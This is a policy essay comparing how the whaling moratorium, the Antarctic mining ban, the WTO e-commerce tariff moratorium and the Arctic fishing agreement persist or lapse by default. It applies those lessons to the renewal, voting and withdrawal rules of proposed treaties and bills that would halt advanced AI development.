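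In 2018 Japan proposed catch limits for plentiful stocks, together with steps towards a lower voting threshold, and lost.

| Year | Proposal | For | Against | Share in favour | Share needed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1982 | Zero catch limits | 25 | 7 | 78% | 75% | Passed |
| 2006 | Declaration that the ban is no longer necessary | 33 | 32 | 51% | over 50% | Passed, with no effect on the limits |
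| 2018 | Japan's catch limits and voting reform | 27 | 41 | 40% | 75% | Failed |
| 2024 | Resolution critical of continued commercial whaling | 37 | 12 | 76% | over 50% | Passed |
| 2024 | South Atlantic whale sanctuary | 40 | 14 | 74% | 75% | Failed |

The two votes of 2024 came at the same meeting. The Environmental Investigation Agency's *IWC affirms ongoing support for the global moratorium on commercial whaling* reports that Norway voted against the resolution and Iceland abstained. The sanctuary would have banned commercial whaling in the South Atlantic separately from the moratorium, and it would have passed if one vote had switched. The three-quarters rule protects the ban, but it also stops the ban's supporters from adding to it. In 2022, several pro-whaling delegations stayed out of the room, which left the meeting without a quorum and prevented a vote on the sanctuary.

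The commission last met in Hobart, Tasmania, from 27 September to 2 October 2026. Antigua and Barbuda and four other countries had proposed a resolution on the "sustainable use" of whales, which would have opened a path back to commercial whaling. *International Whaling Commission rejects push to revive commercial whaling* (Alberts, 2026) reports that the resolution was withdrawn on the last day. *Petition calls on Antigua and Barbuda to support a ban* (The St. Kitts Nevis Observer, 2026) reports that Antigua's similar resolutions of 2022 and 2024 ended the same way.

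The sanctuary proposal failed again, this time by four votes, according to Rhein-Zeitung's *«Bittere Bilanz» in Hobart*. Greenpeace complained that supporters such as Finland and Luxembourg had not come, though two more votes would not have been enough. The campaign group OceanCare says in *IWC70* that Antigua and its allies also tried, and failed, to block the commission's budget. The attempt made sense for a group that could not lift the ban, because the commission that runs the ban needs money every two years even though the ban itself needs no renewal.

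### The opposite default for indigenous hunters

Indigenous communities in Alaska, Greenland and Russia, and islanders in Saint Vincent and the Grenadines, may hunt whales for their own use. For decades their catch limits lasted a few years at a time, and renewing them required three quarters of the votes in the whaling commission. If a renewal had failed, they would have lost their legal right to hunt.

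In May 2002 Japan and its allies blocked the renewal of catch limits for Alaskan and Russian hunters, in protest at the International Whaling Commission's refusal to let Japan's coastal villages hunt. The commission renewed the limits in October, before the old ones ran out. Japan had no dispute with the Alaskans, but the approaching expiry date gave it something to bargain with, as the expiry dates of the EU's sanctions did for Hungary.

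In 2018 the commission voted 58 to 7, with 5 abstentions, to change the default, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin. The limits now renew automatically for six years if scientists find that the hunt will not harm the stock, the hunters have not asked for more, and the commission agrees that they have followed the required process. An Alaskan whaler told delegates that his community could now feed itself without anxiety. The first automatic renewal came in 2024, and nobody opposed it.

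### How whaling countries got round the ban

A government that objects to a change in the Schedule within 90 days does not have to obey it. Norway, Japan, Peru and the Soviet Union objected to the ban. Norway stopped commercial whaling in 1987 but started again in 1993, and it still relies on its objection. The commission can criticise Norway but cannot set its catch. Norwegian officials have used a less cautious version of the commission's procedure to set their quotas.

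Iceland did not object in time, so it was bound by the ban. It left the commission in 1992 and rejoined ten years later with a reservation, a statement that it did not accept the ban. The commission accepted Iceland's return with the reservation by a margin of one vote, and Iceland resumed commercial whaling in 2006. By leaving and rejoining, it obtained nearly the same exemption that an objection would have given it in 1982. A treaty can prevent this by forbidding reservations, or by requiring a returning state to accept every rule that applied to it when it left.

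Japan objected to the halt on commercial whaling, but agreed to withdraw its objection after the United States threatened to cut the catches of Japanese fishing boats in American waters. Its last commercial season under the old rules ended in 1988. But Article VIII of the whaling convention lets any government issue permits to kill whales for research and decide how many whales may be killed. It also requires the researchers to process the dead whales, so the meat can be sold. Japan began research whaling in the Antarctic in 1987 and later extended it to the North Pacific.

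Australia took Japan to the International Court of Justice in 2010 over its second Antarctic programme, which aimed to kill about 850 minke whales a year, along with some fin and humpback whales. In March 2014 the court ruled for Australia by 12 votes to 4. The judges accepted that the programme involved scientific research in a broad sense. But when they examined whether its design made sense for its stated aims, they found that Japan had not justified such large samples or seriously considered non-lethal methods. Since the hunt did not qualify for the research exemption, it broke the ban.

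The judgment ended one programme but left the research exemption in place. Japan killed no whales in the Antarctic the following season, then returned with a new programme that took 333 minke whales a year. Japan also told the court that it would no longer accept the court's jurisdiction over disputes about marine life. The research exemption shows how hard it is to write exceptions to a standing halt. If an AI halt allowed large training runs for safety research and let each government decide which runs qualified, companies might soon relabel much of their work as safety research.

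After losing the 2018 vote, Japan announced that it would leave the commission. It left on 30 June 2019 and resumed commercial whaling the next day, but only in its own waters, where it now sets its own catch limits. A country outside the convention cannot use Article VIII, so Japan gave up its Antarctic hunt, the part of its whaling that had angered other governments most. In 2024 it added fin whales to the hunt in its own waters, although the commission's scientists had not assessed fin whales in the North Pacific since 1975.

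### The compromise that failed in 2010

Before Japan left, the commission tried to bring all three whaling countries back under common rules. The chairman's 2010 proposal would have formally kept the ban for ten years while the commission set fixed catches for Japan, Norway and Iceland. In return, the three countries would have stopped using objections, reservations and research permits to set their own catches.

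In the document sent to members, the International Whaling Commission (2010) named catch limits and international trade as the two hardest issues. The Taipei Times (2010) reported that delegates met in Agadir, Morocco, and gave up after two days of closed talks. Japan blamed the demand that it stop Antarctic whaling altogether.

Anti-whaling groups welcomed the collapse because it left in place the ban they wanted, although whaling continued in practice. The proposal would have allowed Japan to kill 400 Antarctic minke whales a season for five seasons and 200 a season for five more, or 3,000 in all. Japan killed about 2,100 over those ten seasons, because activists' ships disrupted its fleet, the court stopped one season's hunt, and Japan then left the commission. Refusing the deal therefore turned out well for the Antarctic minkes, but the groups could not have known this in 2010. Most of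 the reduction came from events outside the commission, and Japan's departure also ended the commission's authority over it.

### Did the default save the whales?

The votes strongly support the claim that the ban survived because it stayed in force by default. If renewal had required a three-quarters majority, the ban's defenders would have fallen far short in 2006, when they had 32 of 65 votes, and in 2018, when they had 41 of 68. Even a simple majority requirement might have ended the ban in 2006. Some governments might have voted differently if the ban had depended on their votes, and both sides recruited new members with the existing rules in mind. Still, a sunset halt with the same threshold seems very unlikely to have lasted until now.

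It is less clear whether the default reduced whaling. Whalers killed nearly 70,000 whales a year in the 1960s, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin. By the early 1980s, before the ban took effect, the annual catch had already fallen below about 15,000, because many stocks had collapsed and the commission had tightened its limits. *IWC70 Hobart 2026* (Jennifer D., 2026) puts the number killed since 1986 at roughly 1,100 a year, or more than 45,000 in total, which is fewer than whalers killed in a single year in the 1960s.

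Weak demand explains part of the difference. Norway's hunters killed 414 whales in 2024 out of the 1,157 their government allowed, according to The Maritime Executive's *IWC Member States Block Plans to Restart Commercial Whaling* (2024). People in Japan eat a small fraction of the whale meat they ate in the early 1960s. Iceland's government plans to introduce a bill next spring that could permanently end its commercial whaling. The ban probably helped shrink the market, since most countries also forbid trade in whale products, and companies had little reason to invest in new fleets that might never be legal. But an AI halt could not count on a similar decline, because demand for more capable models would probably grow while the halt lasted.

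Some whales have recovered well. *Assessing the recovery of an Antarctic predator from historical exploitation* (Zerbini et al., 2019) estimates that the humpbacks that breed off Brazil fell from about 27,000 to 450 in the 1950s and have since returned to about 25,000. However, the commission had protected southern humpbacks in 1963 and blue whales by 1966, two decades before the moratorium. The recovery owes more to those earlier bans, and to the end of illegal Soviet whaling, than to the 1982 vote. Antarctic blue whales are still at a few per cent of their original number after sixty years of protection.

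The moratorium mattered most for the species that whalers were still hunting in the 1980s, such as minke, Bryde's and sperm whales. Some of those stocks were large enough that the commission's procedure would probably have allowed limited hunting. The default kept the ban on these stocks for longer than was needed to prevent extinction, but it did more to stop people killing whales for profit than any majority on the commission could have done by itself. Members have never agreed on which of these aims the ban serves, and they haven't had to decide because the ban stays in place without a new vote.

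### The Antarctic mining ban

In 1988 the countries that govern Antarctica under the Antarctic Treaty finished a convention that would have allowed mining under strict conditions. The next year Australia and France refused to sign it, and it never took effect. The same countries then negotiated the Madrid Protocol of 1991, which came into force on 14 January 1998. Its Article 7 reads: "Any activity relating to mineral resources, other than scientific research, shall be prohibited."

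The Antarctic mining ban has no end date, though many people believe it expires in 2048. The belief probably comes from Article 25, which lets any consultative party request a review conference once the protocol has been in force for fifty years. The consultative parties are the states that vote on Antarctic affairs because they do substantial research there. There were 26 in 1991 and there are 29 now. If none of them requests a conference, the ban's legal status will not change when the fifty years end on 14 January 2048.

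If the conference does meet, it can change the ban by a different procedure from the one that applies today:

| Step | Ordinary amendment, at any time | Review conference, from 2048 |
|---|---|---|
| Adopting a change | All consultative parties | A majority of all parties, including three quarters of the original 26 consultative parties (20 states) |
| Bringing it into force | Ratification by all consultative parties | Ratification by three quarters of consultative parties (22 of today's 29), including all of the original 26 |

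Any one of the original 26 could therefore still keep the ban in force by refusing to ratify. Article 25 adds that the ban continues until binding rules on mining are in force, including an agreed way to decide whether any mining is acceptable and on what terms. A conference that wanted to lift the ban would have to adopt those rules in the same amendment. The Antarctic negotiators wrote this condition into the treaty from the start, whereas the whaling commission added its demand for an inspection scheme later, by resolution. The mining rules must also protect the positions of both the seven countries that claim parts of Antarctica and the many that reject those claims, so writing the rules would reopen a dispute that the Antarctic Treaty set aside in 1959.

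The United States would not accept a ban that one country could preserve forever, so the negotiators added a way out. If a change adopted by the conference has not come into force within three years, any party may give notice and leave the protocol two years later. Even if a conference adopted a change at the start of 2048, nobody could leave by this route before 2053. Seven of the original 26 could close the route by voting against the change at the conference, because adoption requires 20 of the 26.

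The exit clause changes the bargaining after such a vote. A state that opposes mining could block ratification, but the ban would then probably no longer cover everyone. Countries that wanted to mine could leave and operate without the new rules, so the opponent might prefer to ratify rules it disliked. The negotiators thus made the ban a strong default at first and a weaker one once most of the original members had agreed on a replacement.

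The protocol also forbids reservations, so a country cannot do what Iceland did in the whaling commission. But the Antarctic ban has faced little pressure so far, because mining there would be extremely expensive and companies can find the same minerals and oil elsewhere. The ban came before the industry had workers, investors or customers, whereas the whaling ban applied to an existing industry, as an AI halt would.

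The research exemption could become a weak point if this changes. Russian ships have carried out seismic surveys of the seabed off Antarctica, and Russia's state geological company has published estimates of the oil and gas there. Russia says the surveys are scientific, while critics suspect it is prospecting. The same survey can serve both purposes, and the protocol contains no test for distinguishing them.

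## Renewal by decision and renewal by silence: digital tariffs and Arctic fishing

One country's refusal can keep the Antarctic mining ban in force, but in the World Trade Organization (WTO) and the central Arctic Ocean, one country's refusal to renew a halt ends it. WTO members promised in 1998 not to charge customs duties on electronic transmissions, such as software downloads, e-books and streamed films. In 2018 nine states and the European Union agreed to keep commercial fishing vessels out of the high seas around the North Pole. If no government acts when these promises come up for renewal, the WTO moratorium lapses, while the Arctic ban continues for another five years.

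### A temporary promise, renewed for 28 years

The 1998 declaration required consensus for any extension. At the WTO, a decision passes by consensus if no member present formally objects. The WTO's founding treaty allows a vote when consensus fails, but members almost never hold one, so in practice any of the 166 members can block a renewal.

The moratorium on digital tariffs lapsed twice between 1999 and 2004, according to South Centre's *Unpacking the WTO MC13 Decision on the Work Programme on Electronic Commerce* (2024), a policy brief from an organisation of developing countries. The Seattle conference of 1999 broke down without a declaration, which left no moratorium in place until November 2001. The moratorium lapsed again after the Cancún conference of September 2003, and members restored it at the end of July 2004. No member introduced duties in either gap. News reports tend to omit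 these gaps and describe an unbroken series of renewals every two years, as Channels TV's *WTO Meeting Ends Without Fresh Agreement On E-Commerce Tariff Exemptions* (2026) does.

Renewal became harder as digital trade grew. India, Indonesia and South Africa objected that the moratorium cost them revenue. Malay Mail's *What the WTO e‑commerce moratorium is* (2026) cites a UN estimate that developing countries could have lost $10 billion in 2017. It also cites an OECD study which found that these countries could largely make up the loss by charging value added tax on imported digital services. Neither finding can be very firm, because members have never agreed on what counts as an electronic transmission.

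Supporters of the moratorium won renewals mainly by promising to study it. In the WTO's *Work Programme on Electronic Commerce* (2022), ministers promised to intensify their discussions and review the moratorium's scope, definition and impact. Two years later they promised to examine more evidence of its effect on development, and to discuss training, technical assistance and "digital industrialization", a term African governments had promoted since 2017. Supporters gave up little by making these concessions. By the South Centre's account, the work programme had produced no proposals for action in more than 22 years.

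A more valuable concession was a second moratorium, on certain complaints under TRIPS, the WTO's agreement on intellectual property. It stopped members from bringing cases against measures that broke no rule but reduced the benefits they had expected. Several developing countries wanted to keep it, while the United States wanted to end it. According to Down To Earth's *WTO MC14*, members negotiated the two moratoria as a package at earlier conferences.

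### Putting the default in writing

At the 2024 Abu Dhabi conference, Brazil and Pakistan joined the countries that wanted the duty moratorium to end. Negotiators considered four options. Two would have extended it to the next conference, one with a review at that point and the other with a statement that it would then expire. A third would have either left the moratorium out of the decision or terminated it, and the fourth would have terminated both the moratorium and the work programme.

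India and Indonesia proposed saying nothing about the moratorium. The South Centre argues that this suited them better than seeking an agreement to terminate it, because the moratorium would then have continued unless every member agreed to end it. This overstates the danger, because the previous renewal had already set 31 March 2024 as the last possible day, and a failed proposal to terminate would not have moved that date. Still, opponents had nothing to gain by proposing a decision, since the moratorium would end without one.

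Fifty-eight members pressed for an extension of the moratorium, and ministers agreed to it minutes before the closing session. Under the final draft, the WTO's *Work Programme on Electronic Commerce* (2024), the moratorium would last until the next conference or 31 March 2026, whichever came first. The next sentence reads: "The moratorium and the Work Programme will expire on that date." The opponents had accepted two more years in return for an explicit expiry, so that nobody could later claim that the moratorium continued by default.

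### How the moratorium lapsed in Yaoundé

When ministers met in Yaoundé, Cameroon, in March 2026, even some former opponents wanted the moratorium to continue for a time. The United States proposed making it permanent, as did a group that included Switzerland. Brazil and the African, Caribbean and Pacific countries separately proposed extending it to the next conference, normally two years away. According to *India's digital trade dilemma deepens after WTO duty moratorium lapses* (Ambey, 2026), India was willing to continue it until 2030 if the TRIPS moratorium was extended for as long. India's interests had changed, since its exports of digitally delivered services reached $328 billion in 2025.

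Ministers could not agree on the length of the extension. IISD's *World Trade Organization 14th Ministerial Conference Outcomes* reports that the last draft listed options between four and six years. Near midnight on 29 March, the WTO's director-general, Ngozi Okonjo-Iweala, told delegations that the draft was "still missing some important numbers" and that both moratoria would expire at the end of the month. The Cameroonian minister chairing the meeting said they had run out of time. *MC14 Reactions* (2026) reprints both statements.

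Given these statements and the 2024 wording, the moratorium almost certainly lapsed. The exact day is open to argument because the conference ended early on 30 March and the decision tied the expiry to whichever date came first.

It is harder to establish who ended the moratorium. Neither the chair nor the director-general named a country that had objected. USTR's *Press Release Regarding the WTO's 14th Ministerial Conference* (2026) says that 164 members had agreed to an extension to the end of 2030 and that Brazil and Turkey blocked it. Delegates from Africa, South America and Asia blamed the American negotiating strategy, according to Third World Network, a group critical of the moratorium. The delegates spoke anonymously, and USTR represents a party to the dispute. The two accounts are compatible, though, because Brazil would not accept the long extension and the United States apparently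 would not settle for the short one.

Ministers had agreed on a plan for reforming the WTO, but they could not formally adopt it without a deal on digital duties. The TRIPS moratorium lapsed as well, because some developing countries had linked its length to that of the duty moratorium.

Ministers sent the drafts to the General Council, which runs the WTO between conferences. McLoone (2026) reports in *WTO General Council Meeting Concludes Without Decisions* that the council met on 5 and 6 October without reaching a decision, and that the moratorium remained lapsed.

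### Free to charge, but not charging

There is little sign that any government has used its new freedom to charge duties on digital goods. In July Ambey found no rush to do so, though a press report could miss an unpublicized change in one country's tariff schedule. Indonesia was the best prepared, since in 2024 it was the only country with a regulation for charging such duties, according to the US-ASEAN Business Council's *Extension of WTO E-Commerce Moratorium*, and its rate was zero.

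The law firm Hogan Lovells expected little immediate effect because collecting such duties requires new legal rules and procedures, and many countries have banned them in separate trade agreements. The United States and 22 other members, including Japan, Mexico and Britain, promised not to charge the duties at least until the General Council met in May.

A more lasting substitute is an agreement on electronic commerce that includes its own ban on duties. Sixty-six members, with about 70 per cent of world trade, decided in Yaoundé to bring it into force among themselves, according to the WTO's *Members adopt a pathway to bring E‑Commerce Agreement into force* (2026). The ban would bind only those members, so it can't restore the promise for everyone else. The 66 would like to make the agreement part of WTO law, but that also takes consensus, and other members are blocking it. Trade β Blog's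 *General Council chair acknowledges WTO reform schedule is ‘overloaded’* (2026) reports that at the October council the United States even objected to the director-general's role as keeper of the agreement's documents.

### A fishing ban before there were any boats

The Arctic agreement covers about 2.8 million square kilometres of ocean, an area slightly larger than the Mediterranean. The fishing zones of Canada, Greenland, Norway, Russia and the United States surround it, but the law of the sea allows vessels from any country to fish there. Ice used to make this impossible. By the time of the negotiations, up to 40 per cent of the area was open water in summer, according to IISD.

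The five coastal states promised in July 2015 to keep their own boats out until there were rules for fishing there. This would have achieved little if fleets from further away moved in. In the late 1980s, foreign trawlers fished pollock so heavily in an unregulated part of the Bering Sea that the stock collapsed within a few years. From December 2015, the coastal states therefore negotiated with China, Iceland, Japan, South Korea and the EU, which all had large high-seas fleets. The resulting agreement has ten parties, these five and the coastal states, with Denmark signing for Greenland and the Faroe Islands. It could enter into force only once all ten had ratified it, so none could stay outside it and fish while the others held back. It entered into force on 25 June 2021.

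As with Antarctic mining, agreement was easier because no industry existed yet. The treaty text, reproduced in Fisheries and Oceans Canada's *Agreement to prevent unregulated high seas fisheries in the central Arctic Ocean*, describes commercial fishing as unlikely to become viable in the near future. Joining also gave states with distant-water fleets a say over any later fishery. Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs lists securing Japanese fishing opportunities in the area among its reasons for joining.

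The parties also did not give up fishing permanently. They agreed to set up a joint research programme, to meet at least every two years and to consider whether the stocks could support a sustainable fishery. A party may let its vessels fish commercially under the rules of a regional fisheries organisation, or under interim rules that the ten adopt together. One such organisation, the North-East Atlantic Fisheries Commission, already has authority over part of the area. Parties may also allow small-scale exploratory fishing under separate rules. The ten can adopt new interim or exploratory rules only by consensus, so any one party can block such rules during a term.

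### Article 13 and the date for objecting

When a term runs out, the power of a single party reverses, because its objection can now stop the agreement from being extended. Article 13 keeps the agreement in force for sixteen years and then for successive five-year terms, "unless any Party" formally objects to an extension. This is automatic renewal, in which a measure continues for another term unless someone objects in time. ArcticToday's *The International Agreement to Prevent Unregulated Fishing in the High Seas* wrongly says that the parties "can decide to renew" after sixteen years, but renewal needs no decision.

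A party can object either at the last meeting of the parties before the term expires or by writing to Canada, which keeps the treaty's documents, at least six months before the expiry. The first term ends in June 2037, so a letter must arrive by late December 2036. The last meeting could be later than that. If it took place in April 2037, a government that had missed the deadline for letters could still object there, two months before the term ran out, and end the agreement. The other nine parties could prepare for its end only if they knew the objection was coming.

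One objection ends the agreement for all ten parties. A party can also withdraw under article 12 at any time with six months' notice, which leaves the others bound. A government that only wants its own boats to fish would do better to withdraw, since its competitors would still be under the ban, but the remaining parties would have a duty to deter those boats if their fishing undermined the agreement, by whatever means international law allows. An objection would end that duty along with the agreement. Threatening to object also gives a government more bargaining power than threatening to withdraw, because the other nine would lose the whole ban, much as the other EU governments stood to lose their sanctions on Russia.

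### What each rule asks of an opponent

WTO conferences and meetings of the Arctic parties treat silence and objection in almost the same way. In both, a proposal passes by consensus if nobody formally objects, so a government that stays silent has consented. They differ in what must happen before anyone has to object. To renew the WTO moratorium, members must put a text with a date in it to a meeting before the old term runs out. In 2018, the Arctic parties wrote the text for all their future renewals.

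| Situation as a term runs out | WTO moratorium | Arctic fishing ban |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody does anything | Lapses | Continues for five years |
| Everyone wants to continue, but they disagree on how long | Lapses | Continues for five years |
| The meeting runs out of time | Lapses | Continues, unless somebody has objected |
| One government formally objects | Lapses | Ends for all ten |

If the same governments have the same objections, automatic renewal can therefore preserve a halt that would lapse under renewal by decision, but never the reverse. The choice of rule makes no difference when a government is determined to end the halt and willing to say so.

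Opponents of the WTO moratorium seldom have to object openly. They can ask for a shorter extension, link it to another dispute or delay until the moratorium expires, all while saying that they support renewal on the right terms, and they may mean it. Brazil had proposed its own extension, so it could fairly say that it had not wanted the moratorium to lapse. A government that wants to end the Arctic fishing ban must file an objection under its own name when it could have stayed silent, so the other nine parties will know whom to blame. This deters a government that cares about its reputation with the others, but one that has already fallen out with them would lose less by objecting.

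If the WTO moratorium had renewed automatically every two years, it would probably have survived Yaoundé. Brazil wanted a renewal of about that length, and the United States would have been unlikely to object that two years was too short. It is less clear whether the moratorium would have lasted until then. India, Indonesia and South Africa had opposed earlier renewals before letting them pass, and each could have used a formal objection to demand the same concessions. They would also have had to agree to automatic renewal, and the opponents in Abu Dhabi had insisted on automatic expiry.

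The ten Arctic parties agreed to automatic renewal when the fishing ban cost them nothing, and no government will have to decide whether to object until late 2036. By then some of them may have found fish worth catching. If so, all ten will know where to look, because the agreement requires a shared research programme.

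## What AI halts say about their own ending

Readers of the Arctic fishing agreement can work out what will happen in June 2037 if no government acts. Texts about halting AI are rarely this clear. Most set a condition for resuming development but do not specify who decides whether developers have met it, or what happens while people disagree.

### The appeals of 2023 and 2025

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of powerful technologies, published the open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments*. It called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. It proposed that the laboratories and outside experts use the time to write shared safety protocols, and that governments impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not stop quickly.

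The letter's "at least" six months set a minimum but no maximum, and the end of the pause did not depend on finishing the protocols. If the experts had still been arguing over a draft in the seventh month, the signatories could have said that the pause should continue, and a laboratory could have said that it had already complied. Since the pause was voluntary, the laboratory's reading would have prevailed. This was never tested, because no major laboratory paused.

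The same institute organised a much shorter statement in October 2025. It called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence (AI that far surpasses people at nearly all mental tasks), "not lifted before" there is both strong public support and broad scientific consensus that developers will build it safely and controllably.

The statement proposes a standing halt, so the prohibition continues if scientists remain divided. It would not end automatically even if both conditions were met, because "not before" only sets the earliest point at which somebody may lift it. The statement does not specify who would lift it, and "broad" consensus could mean 70 per cent of researchers or 95. A government that adopted the wording as law would have to choose a threshold and a way of counting.

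### A compute cap that loosens by itself

In *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap for advanced artificial intelligence*, Miotti and Wasil (2023) drafted a treaty whose main provision is a ban on developing AI systems with more than an agreed amount of computing power. They also proposed negotiations on an agency to enforce it.

If a council cannot agree to change such a cap, the number stays the same, but developers can do more and more within it. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, cite an estimate that the computation needed to train an AI to a given level of ability falls threefold every year, as researchers find better methods. If that rate continued under a cap of *C* operations, then after *t* years developers could reach a level of ability that had originally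 taken:

*C* × 3^*t*

Scher and colleagues propose capping training runs at 10²⁴ operations. By their figures, DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120B took roughly four and five times that many. If training became three times as efficient each year, a run within the cap could match both models in about eighteen months. After five years, it could match a model that would have taken 243 times the cap at the start.

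To keep the halt equally strict, a council would have to cut the cap by two thirds every year. If the council deadlocked, the halt would stay in force but weaken each year. Scher and colleagues therefore want to restrict research into better training methods as well. They acknowledge that banning research is normally a bad idea, but argue that if only computing power were limited, better methods could still make AI more capable. The restrictions would also have to stop sudden advances. They cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, alone cut the necessary computation about sevenfold.

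### A halt until the danger passes

Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has argued for years that superintelligence could wipe out humanity. Their agreement would last until AI development is no longer catastrophically dangerous. They leave the exact test to future debate, but suggest several conditions for lifting the restrictions:

- a field of alignment research (the effort to make AI systems reliably do what people intend) that has been solving problems successfully for years
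- a consensus on which methods would work for superintelligence
- strong controls on the misuse and spread of dangerous systems
- a cautious development project that the whole world can monitor

Governments might add their own conditions, for instance on unemployment or the concentration of power. Each addition makes it less likely that all the conditions will ever hold at once. Scher and colleagues accept that the halt could last for decades. They think a pause of about five years might reduce the risk substantially but might not be enough. They want an agreement that allows for a long halt, even if leaders later decide a shorter one is enough.

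The United States and China would be the first members of the agreement's Executive Council, which could later admit others. With only two members, a majority requires both. If the United States decided that researchers had solved alignment and China disagreed, the restrictions would stay. Neither government could tighten them alone either, so each could block the regular cuts that a compute cap needs. Scher and colleagues prefer a small council because fewer governments have to approve each change, but this helps only while those governments agree.

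The halt could also end even if none of the conditions for lifting it were met. Scher and colleagues expect that leaders who suspected a secret project might have to weigh the danger of letting it succeed against the danger of abandoning the agreement and building superintelligence themselves. Those conditions would not help them decide.

### A more detailed draft

A longer treaty text, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, appears on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. The draft proposes a different council, a fifteen-member Executive Council that would supervise a new International Superintelligence Agency. The council would have the same mix of permanent and elected members as the UN Security Council, but no member would have a veto. The drafters stress that they are not experts in international law and that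 their numbers are guesses.

The treaty would last indefinitely. A conference would review it every three years, but the review would not end it. To amend the main text, a third of the parties would have to support considering the proposal, and then every party would have to accept it. If the council recommended an amendment, it would pass unless a party rejected it within 90 days. Governments could consent by silence, as under the Arctic agreement, but any one of them could keep the treaty as it is by objecting.

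The training limits are much easier to change than the treaty. Article IV of *If Anyone Builds It* bans training runs above 10²⁴ operations, and runs above 10²³ that refine an existing model. The agency's Director-General may propose new limits. If the council doesn't reach consensus within 24 hours, a majority of the members present and voting can adopt the change. Ten members make a quorum, so if only ten attended and all voted, six could raise the cap worldwide.

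A high enough cap would end the halt in practice while the treaty remained in force. The draft requires an amendment for "fundamental revisions" to an article's purpose, which would surely include a thousandfold increase in the cap but probably not a doubling. However, nothing prevents the council from doubling the cap ten times, which would raise it about a thousandfold.

| Decision | Votes needed | If the vote fails |
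|---|---|---|
| Change the training cap | Majority of members present and voting | The cap stays |
| Keep an emergency change after 30 days | Majority of members present and voting | The old cap returns |
| Exempt an activity from the cap | Two thirds of the council | No exemption |
| Inspect a suspected site | Majority of the council | No inspection |
| Appoint or recall the Director-General | Two thirds of the council | No appointment, or no recall |
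| Amend the treaty | All parties | The treaty stays as it is |

Oddly, exempting medical AI from the cap takes ten votes, while raising the cap for everybody takes only eight if all fifteen members vote. Eight governments that wanted to allow one large medical project could therefore not exempt it, but they could permit every developer to train at that scale. The main safeguard is that the Director-General must propose any change to the cap, and eight governments could not replace an unwilling Director-General because that also takes ten votes.

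The Director-General may also change the cap immediately when waiting would create a security risk. The change lapses after thirty days unless the council approves it, which makes it a short sunset measure inside a standing treaty. If someone discovered a cheap way to train dangerous systems and the Director-General cut the cap tenfold, opponents on the council could end the cut by preventing a successful vote for thirty days. This would take eight opponents if every member attended and voted, but only six if they stayed away, because the remaining nine would fall short of a quorum. The draft does not forbid the Director-General from ordering a slightly different cut on the thirty-first day, though that would make the time limit meaningless.

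### When the agency does not answer

For smaller training runs, the draft reverses the default. A government must report any run between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations before it begins. If the agency does not respond within thirty days, the run is approved, according to *If Anyone Builds It*. An agency too overworked or underfunded to respond in time would therefore let training go ahead.

A run is approved by default if the agency does not respond, but the agency can extend its review as often as it likes by giving notice, and the run stays on hold during the extension. The government concerned can appeal to the Director-General or the council, but if the council cannot agree, the hold continues. In effect, the agency chooses for each run whether delay leads to approval or an indefinite hold.

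The draft's rules on verification are stricter. If the agency decides that it cannot tell what a group of AI chips is doing, the owner must switch them off, and inspectors must keep checking that they stay off. By contrast, New START's limits on warheads stayed in force for years after inspections stopped, although nobody could fully verify them.

Under the draft, an inspection of a suspected secret site goes ahead only if a majority of the council approves it. The chemical weapons treaty lets a requested inspection go ahead unless three quarters of its council vote to stop it, so governments with something to hide need fewer allies to block one under the draft. The agency also depends on a budget from the conference of all the parties, and the draft has no rule for what happens if they fail to adopt one. Opponents of the halt could use this gap, as Antigua and its allies tried to do at the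 whaling commission.

### Leaving without the chips

Article XV of *If Anyone Builds It* lets a party withdraw if it decides that extraordinary events have jeopardised its supreme interests, the usual formula in arms treaties. It requires twelve months' notice, compared with three months under the Non-Proliferation Treaty and New START.

During those months, the departing state must help the agency certify that the state will be unable to build dangerous AI after it leaves. It has to hand over or disable its chip-making equipment and every group of chips more powerful than sixteen H100s, which are Nvidia processors for AI. Sixteen H100s cost around $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect many universities as well as the big companies.

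Even after the state has left, the treaty's members may take "Protective Actions" against it if there is credible evidence that it is working towards superintelligence. These actions are meant as a last resort after measures such as sanctions, and range from cyber sabotage to military strikes on AI hardware. They must end once the agency certifies that the activity has stopped, or once the attacking state itself decides that the threat has abated.

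If these terms worked, states without the votes to lift the halt could not escape it by withdrawing, because they would have to leave their chips behind.

But a government determined to build superintelligence would be unlikely to give up its best computers first. It could keep them, ignore the rest of the notice period and dare the other governments to respond. Strikes might stop a small country, but against the United States or China they could start a nuclear war. The draft justifies such strikes as self-defence, but international lawyers strongly dispute whether a state may attack before an attack on it is imminent.

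The exit terms might also keep governments from joining, since even leaving would not restore their freedom. But a treaty that is easy to leave may not hold when it matters most. *If Anyone Builds It* notes that the 1987 treaty banning American and Soviet intermediate-range missiles also had no end date. The United States withdrew in 2019, citing Russian violations, and Russia announced in 2025 that it would no longer abide by it.

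### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

The bill that Sanders and Casar unveiled on 23 September 2026 would ban superintelligence permanently and pause other advanced AI development. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, their short summary of the bill, says the pause would last until a new federal regulator is "up and running" and has established clear rules and a process for reviewing models. This condition has no date, so the pause would continue if nobody acted.

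Many people could therefore prolong the pause. Congress would have to fund the new department, the president would have to nominate somebody to lead it, and the Senate would have to confirm the nominee. The department would then need to hire staff, draft its rules and consult the public. A delay at any of these steps, intended or not, would extend the pause.

Companies often benefit when their regulator is short of money and staff, but here a weak regulator would keep AI companies from training. They would therefore have good reason to lobby for a department that was well funded and quick to start work. Like a state government facing a shutdown, they would suffer from the default and want to end it. Supporters of the pause would have the opposite incentive and might find reasons to hold up a nominee or a budget.

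The companies would want rules soon, whether or not they were good. A president who sympathised with them could appoint someone to issue brief, permissive rules within months. Such rules could still meet the sponsors' request for "clear" rules. A department whose leaders preferred the pause could keep revising its drafts, as the whaling commission did with its inspection scheme. American courts can order an agency to finish a rule that it has unreasonably delayed, but such cases tend to be slow.

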